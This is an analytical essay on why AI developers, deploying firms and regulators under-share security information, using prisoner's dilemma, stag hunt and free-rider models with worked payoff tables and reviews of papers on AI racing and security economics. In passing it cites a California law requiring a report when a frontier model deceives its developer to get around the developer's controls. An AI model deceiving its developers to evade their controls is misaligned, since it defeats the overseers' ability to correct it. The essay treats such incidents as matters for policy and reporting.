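# The prisoner's dilemma among AI developers, firms and regulators: information sharing, trust and cyber vulnerability

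## What the stakeholders know and whom they could tell

In game theory, the prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason not to. It is one way to describe a problem among the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), the firms that use their systems and the authorities that oversee them. Each learns things about the dangers of AI systems that would help the others protect themselves, such as a trick that gets past a model's safeguards or the methods of a group trying to steal a model. But sharing this information may help a competitor, alarm customers or invite an investigation. If everyone keeps quiet for these reasons, everyone goes on suffering attacks and failures that somebody else has already seen.

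*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar situation, in which a failure or attack that one organisation discovers often stays unknown to the others until it happens again. The agenda draws on the opinions of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked sharing information and incidents second among security priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from several of the recommendations, though their disclosure does not list information sharing among them.

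### The stakeholders

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They test each model before release and hold its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model. According to Gekker and colleagues, this small group holds much of the field's most security-critical knowledge.

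Most other organisations are deployers of the models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, defines a deployer as an entity that uses AI systems inside an organisation or in what it offers to customers. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, a deployer uses a system under its own authority, while a provider develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies the Act's definition of a deployer to a large set of AI incidents. One company can be both provider and deployer, as when a social network runs its own public chatbot.

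A bank that uses another company's model to answer customers sees failures that the developer may never notice. Automated monitoring does not catch every failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Evidence of problems is also spread among cloud companies, partner firms and application developers, so no single organisation sees all of it.

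Outside evaluators such as Irregular test models they did not build. Irregular does red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points) and security audits for both developers and governments. The access a developer grants limits what such a firm can learn, and the terms of that access limit what it can tell others. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to place independent evaluators inside the laboratories with an employee's access and a right to publish, which would loosen both limits.

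Operators of essential services, such as power grids and hospitals, mostly don't build AI. They run the software that attackers target and may see a new kind of attack before anyone else does, but they may also be the last to be warned of one.

Regulators write or enforce rules, and some also receive incident reports. Under the AI Act, these reports go to national market surveillance authorities; under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, they go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Government AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models and advise but generally cannot enforce rules. Governments may also know, through their intelligence agencies, which foreign services are trying to get into an AI laboratory, and Gekker and colleagues want them to pass some of that classified material to the companies.

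### Five kinds of information

Vulnerabilities are the most obvious information to share. A vulnerability is a flaw in an AI system or other software that an attacker can exploit. A jailbreak, for example, is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026, members of the Forum have exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks. The Forum is an industry body made up of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which share information under a voluntary agreement from March 2025. Gekker and colleagues note that a vulnerability may stop mattering within months as models change.

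Threat information describes the attacker, including who is trying to get in, by what route, and what traces the attempt leaves. For example, the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three rivals share signs of "adversarial distillation", in which an outsider violates a developer's terms by training a cheap imitation of its model on the model's own answers. OpenAI confirmed its part; Google and Anthropic declined to comment. The companies warn that such copies could lack safety limits, but the copies also take their customers, so the case is weak evidence of how freely they would share information when they had no commercial gain from it.

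If a deployer's chatbot shows one customer's records to another, that is an incident. If an engineer catches the fault before release, it is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues show that the definitions in use differ on where to draw the line between the two. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes alleged "near harm" events, whereas the AI Act's "serious incident" requires that harm has occurred.

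Capabilities of concern are model abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting without human control. The developer is usually the first to know of one, from its own tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which says the company "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The evaluation withheld full marks because words such as "may" and "aim to" leave the company so much discretion.

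The remaining kind of information is about remedies, namely safety methods. The Forum's members have used what they shared to develop datasets for testing how models handle dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or cybersecurity with both harmless and dangerous uses. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) explains that sharing such knowledge helps because a developer that hears of a new risk, or of how others deal with it, can revise its own safety plan before it meets the risk itself. The companies had already accepted this principle in the voluntary commitments of 2023, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines. They undertook to "work toward" sharing information on dangerous capabilities and on attempts to circumvent safeguards, and to join a forum for common standards and best practices.

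### Two senses of cyber vulnerability

In discussions of AI, "cyber vulnerability" can refer to a flaw in an AI system. Examples include susceptibility to jailbreaks, susceptibility to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted material in a model's training data, and more ordinary security flaws through which a thief could reach the model's weights. The developer can usually do most of the repair, but deployers remain exposed until it does.

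The phrase can also refer to a flaw that someone finds with the help of AI in ordinary software, such as a browser or the control system of a water plant. Gekker and colleagues write that more capable AI systems help attackers to identify vulnerabilities and to launch or widen attacks. They add that AI-written code can also speed up the deployment of vulnerable software. The model's developer can repair very little of this. Whoever maintains the software has to write the fix, and then every organisation that runs the software has to install it. A frontier developer whose model is good at finding such flaws therefore has information that matters to people far outside its own industry, many of whom have never dealt with the developer.

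The same model can raise both problems at once. A jailbreak is a flaw in the AI system, and if it lets people use the model to find vulnerabilities in other software, it harms the owners of that software.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes them as follows.

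| | Purpose | Timing | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Learning together and preventing harm | Continuous, often before anything goes wrong | Several ways, among companies, researchers and governments |
| Incident reporting | Keeping an authority aware of safety and security problems | After an incident, within a set period | One way, usually from a company to an authority |
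| Incident response | Containing the damage and repairing it | As soon as someone identifies the incident | Depends on the case |

Suppose a developer finds a prompt that makes its model write working attack code. Warning other developers, whose models may have the same weakness, is information sharing. If a criminal then uses the prompt to shut down a hospital's computers and the law requires the developer to notify an authority, that notice is an incident report. The response is the work of the engineers who block the prompt and any outside specialists who help trace what the criminal did.

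A legal threshold usually triggers incident reporting. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Act allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. A deployer of a high-risk system must notify the provider first and then the authority, but *The Law of Stop* proposes that the deployer notify both at the same time.

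The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. Few near misses meet a legal threshold, and the Forum fears that a broad duty to report would discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. The argument is worth considering, but the Forum's members are among the companies that such a duty would bind, so they also have an interest in keeping it narrow. The law does cover some near misses. Even if nobody has come to harm, SB 53 requires a report when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, provided that the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

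*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses "incident reporting" more loosely still, to include near misses and threat intelligence. Under the Forum's usage, a developer that privately briefs a government agency about a worrying test result is engaged in information sharing, because no event required it to give the briefing.

### The standard prisoner's dilemma

Game theory offers a compact way to ask why a company that would gain from a shared stock of warnings would decline to add to it. A game is a situation in which a player's best choice depends on what other players do. Each player follows a strategy, or plan of action, and each outcome gives each player a payoff, a number that shows how that player ranks the outcome. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, only the order of the numbers matters in the simplest games, so a payoff of 3 is better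 than a payoff of 1, but not three times as good. Players count as moving simultaneously whenever neither knows the other's choice, even if one decided months earlier.

The prisoner's dilemma is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues at the RAND Corporation play such a game a hundred times in 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get only token sentences on a minor charge.

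Two developers, A and B, now take the place of the prisoners. Each has found a different jailbreak that works on both companies' models and must decide whether to share it. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A company that withholds while its rival shares gets 5, the temptation payoff (T), because it can repair both flaws and has given nothing away. Each company gets 3, the reward (R), when both share, and 1, the punishment (P), when both withhold. The lone sharer gets 0, the sucker's payoff (S), because it has helped a competitor and learned nothing. Any game in which both players rank the outcomes T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the exact numbers. Whether real developers rank them this way is an empirical question, and if they don't, they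 are playing a different game.

If B shares, A gets 3 by sharing and 5 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 0 by sharing and 1 by withholding. Withholding is therefore A's dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others choose, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both withhold and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had shared. Mutual withholding is also the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. A company that started sharing alone would drop from 1 to 0, whereas under mutual sharing either company could go from 3 to 5 by withholding.

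A does better by withholding even if it is certain that B will share, so the argument does not depend on suspicion. In a single round, even a sincere promise from B does not change A's best choice unless it also changes A's payoffs. Each player needs to know only how it ranks the four outcomes itself. A large developer and a small one may value the outcomes very differently, but the dilemma remains as long as each ranks its own four payoffs in the same order. For repeated games, theorists often add the condition that R be at least the average of T and S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The numbers above meet this condition, since R is 3 and the average is 2.5.

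With more than two players, a single member that withholds information becomes a free rider, using what others contribute without contributing in turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which members are tempted to do this: what a member receives depends mainly on others' contributions, the member is likely to lose more by contributing than it gains, and its choice has little effect on how much the rest contribute. If every member reasons this way, nobody contributes and there is nothing for anyone to use. The third condition fits a pool of thousands of deployers better than a group of six frontier developers, where the others may well notice that one member has stopped sharing.

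## When withholding is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is another game

The jailbreak example took its four payoffs as given. Breaking them down into their causes makes it easier to judge whether real companies face a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose that two firms each hold one piece of security information and must decide whether to share it. Three quantities determine the payoffs:

- c is what sharing costs the firm that does it, for example in staff time, legal risk and help to a competitor.
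- b is what the information is worth to the firm that receives it.
- s is what the sharer gets back because the industry as a whole has fewer accidents. A serious accident at one AI company could turn customers and lawmakers against all of them, so a firm gains something by preventing a rival's accident.

If both firms share, each gets b + s − c. If only one shares, it gets s − c and the other gets b. If neither shares, both get 0.

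Sharing changes a firm's own payoff by s − c, whatever the other firm does, so withholding is the dominant strategy if s is less than c. But sharing also changes the two firms' combined payoff by b + s − c, so if b + s is more than c, both firms do better when both share than when both withhold. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when both conditions hold.

Suppose b = 5, s = 1 and c = 3. If both firms share, each gets 5 + 1 − 3 = 3. If only one shares, it gets 1 − 3 = −2 and the other gets 5. Each firm gains 2 by withholding, whatever the other does, so both withhold and each gets 0 when each could have had 3.

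Mutual withholding is sometimes better for both firms than mutual sharing. If c were 7, for example, each firm would end up with −1 if both shared, so both would prefer to keep quiet. This might still leave their customers worse off, but customers aren't players in this game.

If s rises to 4, perhaps because the information concerns a flaw that could cause a disaster for the whole industry, a firm gains 1 by sharing, whatever the other does. Sharing is then the dominant strategy, and nobody has to compel the firms as long as they understand their own interests.

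In the final case, s is 1 again and each firm gets a bonus of 3 when both share. The bonus could arise if each firm has seen half of an attacker's tracks and neither half is enough to identify the attacker.

| Payoff to a firm when | s = 1 | s = 4 | s = 1, with a bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both share | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| it shares alone | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| only the other shares | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| neither shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |
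| The game | Prisoner's dilemma | Sharing is dominant | Stag hunt |

In a stag hunt, or assurance game, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates and defecting is best if the other defects. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) traces the name to a story by Rousseau about hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer. If a hare runs past, one of them may go after it and leave the others with nothing.

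With the bonus, a firm gets 6 by sharing and 5 by withholding if the other firm shares, but −2 by sharing and 0 by withholding if the other withholds. Mutual sharing and mutual withholding are therefore both Nash equilibria. If a firm thinks the other will share with probability p, its expected payoff from sharing is 3p − 2 higher than from withholding, so it should share only if p is above two thirds.

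The remedy therefore depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs have to change. Either legal protection that brought the cost of sharing below 1 or a penalty of more than 2 for withholding would be enough. In the stag hunt, each firm already wants to share if the other does, so it only needs assurance that the other will, which a believable promise can provide.

### Coordination failure

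In the strict sense, a "coordination failure" occurs when players settle in the worse of two or more equilibria, though people sometimes use the term for any breakdown of cooperation. Two firms that both withhold information in the stag hunt fit the strict definition, but two that do so in the prisoner's dilemma don't, because that game has no better equilibrium. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, a survey of laboratory experiments, note that the term can also mean missing every equilibrium, as when one firm in the stag hunt shares and the other doesn't.

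The bonus creates the better equilibrium by making the firms' choices strategic complements, so when one firm shares more, the other wants to share more too. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, found that strategic complements can produce several equilibria, which economists can often rank from better to worse for everyone.

Experiments give some support to assurance as the remedy for a stag hunt. In an experiment by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992), which Devetag and Ortmann describe, each player chose between a safe option worth 800 points and a risky one worth 1,000 if the partner also chose it and nothing otherwise. The risky option was therefore worth choosing only if the player was more than 80% sure that the partner would choose it too. Coordination failure was widespread when the players could not communicate, remained significant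 when only one could send a message, and disappeared when both could.

Larger groups had more trouble. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 people choose numbers from 1 to 7, and earnings depended on the lowest number anyone chose. The groups quickly fell to the worst of the seven equilibria, although pairs who kept the same partner reached the best one. Other experimenters found that groups succeeded more often when the best equilibrium paid more, which is like raising the bonus in the sharing game.

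Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. I am cautious about applying this to AI companies, because the players in these experiments could read everyone's payoffs from a table. A company doesn't know its rival's legal risks or how much the rival would gain by keeping quiet, so it may not know that it is in a stag hunt.

### The claim that AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma

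Most of the debate about games between AI developers concerns the race to build more capable systems, in which defecting means cutting safety work to go faster. The claim that this race is a prisoner's dilemma rests on five premises:

1. Most of the reward goes to whoever develops a system first.
2. Safety work uses time and money that could have gone into speed.
3. If its rivals are careful, a developer gains more from getting ahead than it loses from the extra risk of cutting its own safety work.
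4. If its rivals cut their safety work, a developer that stays careful does worse than one that cuts as well.
5. If everyone cuts, nobody gets ahead, and everyone's systems are more dangerous than before.

If these premises are true, cutting safety work is a dominant strategy, yet all the developers would prefer that all of them were careful.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out much of the case for these premises in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while they worked at OpenAI. The first company to market can acquire scarce hardware, data and talent, and can make it costly for customers to switch. But they concede that AI may have no first-mover advantage. Later companies can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that this is often worth more than being first.

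The prisoner's dilemma also assumes that developers gain from cutting safety work, which may not be true. Drug companies want to reach the market quickly too, but Askell and colleagues think that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs costly enough to prevent a race to the bottom. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge a model's safety and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. That judgement was about 2019, and new laws or lawsuits could change it.

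Askell and colleagues' argument doesn't require a prisoner's dilemma. They define a collective action problem as one in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each player believes that defecting is in its interest given what it expects the others to do. This definition includes a stag hunt between players who distrust each other. In the notation of the previous section, a player cooperates when pR + (1 − p)S is greater than pT + (1 − p)P. Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this comparison, and OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) illustrates them with examples from several industries.

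| Factor | What changes | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises, because the player is more confident that others will cooperate | A company publishes how much it invests in safety |
| Shared upside | R rises, so mutual cooperation is worth more | People who work on fraud and risk at different companies meet to compare methods |
| Low exposure | S rises, so cooperating alone costs less | The EU requires lead-free solder, so a rival that still uses lead can't take sales there |
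| Low advantage | T falls, so exploiting a cooperator gains less | A company that departs from the USB standard makes a plug that doesn't fit |
| Shared downside | P falls, so mutual defection is worse | After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry created a body to inspect its plants |

Unlike the other factors, greater trust helps only if the payoffs would lead a firm to share at some level of trust. In the sharing game without the bonus, a firm that is certain its rival will cooperate still loses 2 by sharing. Askell and colleagues also point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would solve a stag hunt, while the reverse isn't true. A regulator who can't tell which game companies are playing therefore has a reason to change payoffs, though this may cost more than assuring companies that the others will cooperate.

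### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, mathematically models the race as a game between two countries, such as the United States and China. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The model assumes that each country directs its own companies. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk.

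Exactly one country develops AGI first. It receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear the same cost, K, which stands for dangers such as new weapons or a system that nobody can control. A country's expected payoffs are then:

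| | The other keeps to baseline | The other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps to baseline | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1 − x)B − K |
| It accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − K | (A + B)/2 − K |

If the other country accelerates, K is unavoidable, so a country might as well accelerate too. If the other keeps to baseline, the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating but incurs K. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is greater than K. If K is greater, Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game, and it has the structure of a stag hunt.

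For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, a country gains 2, before subtracting K, by accelerating against a cautious rival. When K is 1, it gets 7 by accelerating alone and 6 if both are cautious, so it has a reason to accelerate. When K is 3, it gets only 5 by accelerating alone, so it does better to stay cautious if its rival does. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium, though, because a country that stayed cautious while its rival accelerated would get 1 instead of 3.

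The RAND report gives the condition under which the race would be a prisoner's dilemma, but it puts no real-world values on A, B, x or K, so it does not establish that the race is one, despite its title. It concludes that both countries will accelerate if both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. If both come to think the risks outweigh the benefits, they can cooperate, but only if they can share information and verify what the other is doing. A repeated version of the model also includes the returns that countries earn before AGI arrives.

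The model assumes that both countries see the risks and benefits in the same way, and that one reckless country creates as much danger as two. The paper lists both as assumptions that future work could change. If a second country's racing added enough danger, that country might do better to stay cautious even while its rival raced.

Askell and colleagues note that a company may give too little weight to a catastrophe whose cost exceeds what it could pay. K would then be smaller for a company than for its country, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely among developers than among governments.

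A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), doesn't settle the matter either. Its analysis starts with a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

### The case that the race is a stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, models two sides choosing whether to build a superintelligent AI at all. If neither side builds, nothing happens. A side that builds and keeps control of its AI wins W, and the other side loses the same amount. The builder loses control with probability q, in which case both sides get a disastrous payoff, D. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

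A side that builds alone expects (1 − q)W + qD, compared with 0 if both hold back. Since D is negative, building alone is worse than mutual restraint when q is greater than W/(W + |D|), where |D| is the size of the loss. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 10% if disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay is a reply to a writer who claimed that a treaty could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%. On these payoffs, that claim would be right only if disaster were no worse than winning is good.

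The essay's algebra is correct, but it doesn't support such a general title. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the people in charge estimate q and how they weigh disaster against victory. The essay relies on public statements for q. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given probabilities of at least 10%, but Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the chance is "not zero", which could be below even the 1% threshold. One reader also objected that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing may value winning very highly.

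Using a single value of q is also a problem. A developer with no competitor could take its time, so building alone may be less risky than racing. Suppose that disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and that the chance of it is 12% in a race but only 5% for a lone builder. The race figure is above the essay's threshold of 10%, but building alone is worth 0.95W − 0.45W, or half of W. That is better than mutual restraint, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma after all. When leaders estimate the risk from AI, they presumably have in mind the competitive world they live in, so their estimates may be too high for a lone builder.

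Even in a stag hunt, the players may need a lot of trust. In the essay's model, a side should hold back only if it thinks the probability that the other will hold back is above (1 − q)W/(q|D|). If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is about 90% when q is 11%, and 44% when q is 20%. The essay correctly notes that fear of losing can't turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that builds alone doesn't lose the race. But the worse it is to lose, the more confidence each side needs before it holds back. The author recognises that verification and assurance are the hard part.

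I think the essay does show that a race between companies isn't proof of a prisoner's dilemma, because companies also race in the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast is not clearly in a developer's selfish interest. Nor does racing prove that the companies expect to benefit. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, present a model in which, above a critical market size, firms race to AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

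### From racing to sharing information

Sharing information is a narrower choice than slowing down. As OpenAI explains, developers can cooperate on safety while still competing, and a company can warn its rivals about a jailbreak without slowing its own development. Either the race or the decision to share could therefore be a prisoner's dilemma without the other being one.

The advantage of being first discourages sharing only if the information helps a rival catch up. A jailbreak reveals little about how to train a better model, so this part of c should be small. A detailed account of a dangerous capability might reveal more, especially if it describes how the developer produced that capability. Two companies could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma over one kind of information, while it is in each company's interest to share another.

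The danger of a disaster that hurts everyone also applies to information sharing, but it has a different effect there. In the RAND model, one country's caution prevents the disaster only if the other country is also cautious, so the game becomes a stag hunt when the harm is great. A warning about a flaw can prevent an accident even if the recipient never sends one back. Greater danger therefore raises s, and if s rises above c, sharing becomes the dominant strategy. Sharing is a stag hunt only when the pieces of information are worth more together, as when each party holds half the traces of an attack.

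The five factors apply to sharing with little change. For example, reducing the sharer's legal risk lowers its exposure, and giving less information to members who contribute nothing reduces the advantage of free riding. Trust may be harder to build because a company can't see the warnings its rivals withhold. But companies can exchange warnings many times, whereas in each of these models the race ends when somebody succeeds.

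The payoffs may also differ between the firms. A large developer whose reputation depends on the whole industry's might have an s of 4, while a small deployer has an s of 1. If b is 5 and c is 3 for both, the developer shares and gets 1, and the deployer withholds and gets 5. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because the developer does better by sharing whether or not the deployer shares, but the deployer still withholds its information.

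Sometimes several firms have the same information and only one of them needs to pass it on. Suppose ten deployers notice the same fault in a model. Each gains 5 if the fault is repaired and loses 3 if it warns the developer. Each would rather warn the developer than go without the repair, but would prefer that another deployer did so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a volunteer's dilemma. In a small group whose members can predict one another's choices, the right number may volunteer, but in a group with less information perhaps nobody will. The deployers could solve the problem by agreeing in advance which of them will report faults, since the one they choose would still rather report a fault than leave it unrepaired.

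## Why firms under-share security information: free riding, leaks and competition

The game in the last section treated the cost of sharing and the value of the information as fixed. In practice, both depend on how much firms spend on security, what they charge their customers and who else learns what they share. Economists began to model this in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), bodies through which firms in one sector exchange security information. Two of these models lead to opposite conclusions about whether a firm that receives more information from a rival will itself do more or less.

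### Free riding on another firm's spending

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each hold something worth protecting, such as customer records. Firm 1 spends x₁ on security and would lose L₁ in a breach. It gives firm 2 a portion θ₁ of what its spending yields, where θ₁ is 0 if it shares nothing and 1 if it shares everything. Firm 2 has the same choices. The probability of a breach at firm 1, P₁, depends on its own spending and on θ₂x₂, the part of firm 2's spending that also benefits firm 1. Firm 1 chooses x₁ to minimise its total expected cost:

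P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂)L₁ + x₁

Each extra dollar spent on security reduces the risk by less than the dollar before it, so a firm stops spending when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected losses. Gordon and colleagues also assume that the information a firm receives from others substitutes for its own spending. The more information it receives, the less its next dollar achieves, so it stops spending sooner.

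In an illustrative example that is not from the paper, each firm would lose 100 in a breach, and a firm's probability of a breach is 1/(1 + its own spending + the spending the other firm shares with it).

- **Neither shares.** Each firm minimises 100/(1 + x) + x, which is lowest when x is 9. The probability of a breach is then 10%, so each firm has an expected loss of 10 and spends 9, for a total cost of 19.
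- **Both share everything.** A dollar that the other firm spends now protects a firm as well as its own dollar does, so the two firms stop when they have spent 9 between them. If they split this equally, each has a total cost of 10 + 4.5 = 14.5.
- **Only one shares.** The sharer receives nothing, so it spends 9 and its cost is still 19. The withholder gets the full benefit of that 9, spends nothing and has a cost of 10.

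The table shows these costs, and what happens if sharing also costs a firm 2 because the information might leak. Lower numbers are better.

| A firm's total cost when | No leakage cost | Leakage cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| neither firm shares | 19 | 19 |
| both share | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| only the other firm shares | 10 | 10 |
| only this firm shares | 19 | 21 |

In the first column, sharing has no direct cost and hurts the sharer only through the other firm's reaction. If firm 1 withholds while firm 2 shares, firm 2 spends 9 and firm 1 benefits from all of it. If firm 1 also shares, firm 2 cuts its spending to 4.5, and firm 1 must make up the difference. Gordon and colleagues find the same incentive in their general model, where a firm's costs rise with the portion it shares. This result depends on their assumption that each firm learns how much the other will share before it sets its own budget.

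But if the other firm withholds, a firm's cost is 19 whether it shares or not. Withholding is therefore only weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than sharing and sometimes better. In Gordon and colleagues' formula, the harm a firm does itself by sharing is proportional to what the other firm shares, so it is zero when the other firm shares nothing. One firm sharing while the other withholds is then also an equilibrium, since neither would gain by changing its choice. Gordon and colleagues' statement that mutual withholding is the only equilibrium therefore seems too strong.

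These results don't require firms to share everything. If each firm could pass on only half of what its spending yields, mutual sharing would cost each firm 16, and a firm that withheld from a sharer would pay 14.5. A firm whose rival withheld would still pay 19, whether or not it shared.

### Spending less, and sometimes being less safe

In the illustrative case, the probability of a breach is 10% whether or not the firms share information, because they use it to save money. The last section argued that a firm gets something back from sharing because its industry has fewer accidents. Here it would get nothing back, since its warning only lets its rival reach the same level of safety more cheaply.

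Other assumptions about how spending affects the probability of a breach give other results. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, that probability is 1/((1 + own spending)(1 + shared spending)). If the loss is 100 and a firm begins to receive shared spending of 1, it cuts its own spending from 9 to about 6.1, yet the probability of a breach falls from 10% to 7.1%. In another example, the firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and the probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves 0.14 and its expected loss rises by less than 0.01. However, its customers may be worse off if a breach harms them in ways the firm doesn't pay for.

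Even two firms that share everything spend too little on security, because neither counts what its spending saves the other. In the illustrative case, a single planner for both firms would minimise their total cost, 200/(1 + X) + X, where X is their combined spending. The planner would spend about 13.1, compared with the 9 that the firms choose for themselves. Each firm's cost would fall from 14.5 to 13.6, and the probability of a breach would fall to 7.1%. A rule that forced firms to share would therefore still leave them spending too little, which is why Gordon and colleagues also consider charging each member for the losses of the others.

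### Leakage costs

A leakage cost is what a firm loses when information it shared reaches rivals, customers, attackers or the public. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases involving the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), a reporting centre sponsored by the US government. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services claimed that CERT had passed vulnerabilities the company reported to others, including potential competitors. The company cut its ties with CERT. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

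Even when nothing leaks, sharing security information can take staff time and help competitors. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, note that a firm may keep a defence to itself in the hope that an attack on a competitor will bring it new customers.

Naghizadeh and Liu cite two studies in which companies' market value fell after they announced security breaches. Those studies measured the effect of public announcements, so a confidential warning to other firms would do that much damage only if it leaked. The expected leakage cost is the damage from a leak multiplied by its probability. If a leak would do damage of 40 and has a 5% chance of happening, the expected cost is 2, as in the table.

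Any leakage cost breaks the tie that made withholding only weakly dominant. In the second column, a firm that faces a sharer pays 10 by withholding and 16.5 by sharing. A firm that faces a withholder pays 19 by withholding and 21 by sharing. Withholding is now better in both cases, yet each firm would pay less if both shared (16.5) than if both withheld (19), so this is a strict prisoner's dilemma.

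This prisoner's dilemma is unusual because the two firms' combined cost is 33 when both share and only 31 when one does. One firm's spending can protect both, and then only one of them risks a leak. Two firms that dealt with each other repeatedly could therefore do better by taking turns to share than by both sharing every time, as long as they trusted each other to keep to the arrangement.

### When sharing encourages more sharing

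Gal-Or and Ghose focus on customers. Two firms sell similar products. Each chooses how much to invest in security, t, and what portion of its security information to share, which can again be called θ. They then set their prices, p. Firm 1's sales are:

q₁ = a₁ − kp₁ + hp₂ + B₁

Here a₁ is the basic demand for its product, k measures how many sales it loses when it raises its own price, and h measures how many it gains when its rival raises its price. The closer h is to k, the more alike the products are. B₁ is the effect of security on demand:

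B₁ = t₁ − mt₂ + dθ₂t₂ − g₁

Firm 1's investment attracts customers, while firm 2's investment draws some of them away, and m measures how strong this second effect is. The third term is the spillover. Customers have more confidence in firm 1 if they know it is learning from firm 2's security work, and d measures how much this matters to them. The last term, g₁, is the leakage cost, which rises faster and faster as firm 1 shares more. It falls when firm 2 shares more, because customers who hear about firm 2's breaches may switch to firm 1.

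Firm 1's sharing directly affects demand for its own product only through the leakage cost. It gains indirectly, because sharing raises demand for firm 2's product and firm 2 then charges more. Some of firm 2's customers switch to firm 1, which can raise its price too. The firms profit from sharing partly because it weakens price competition between them.

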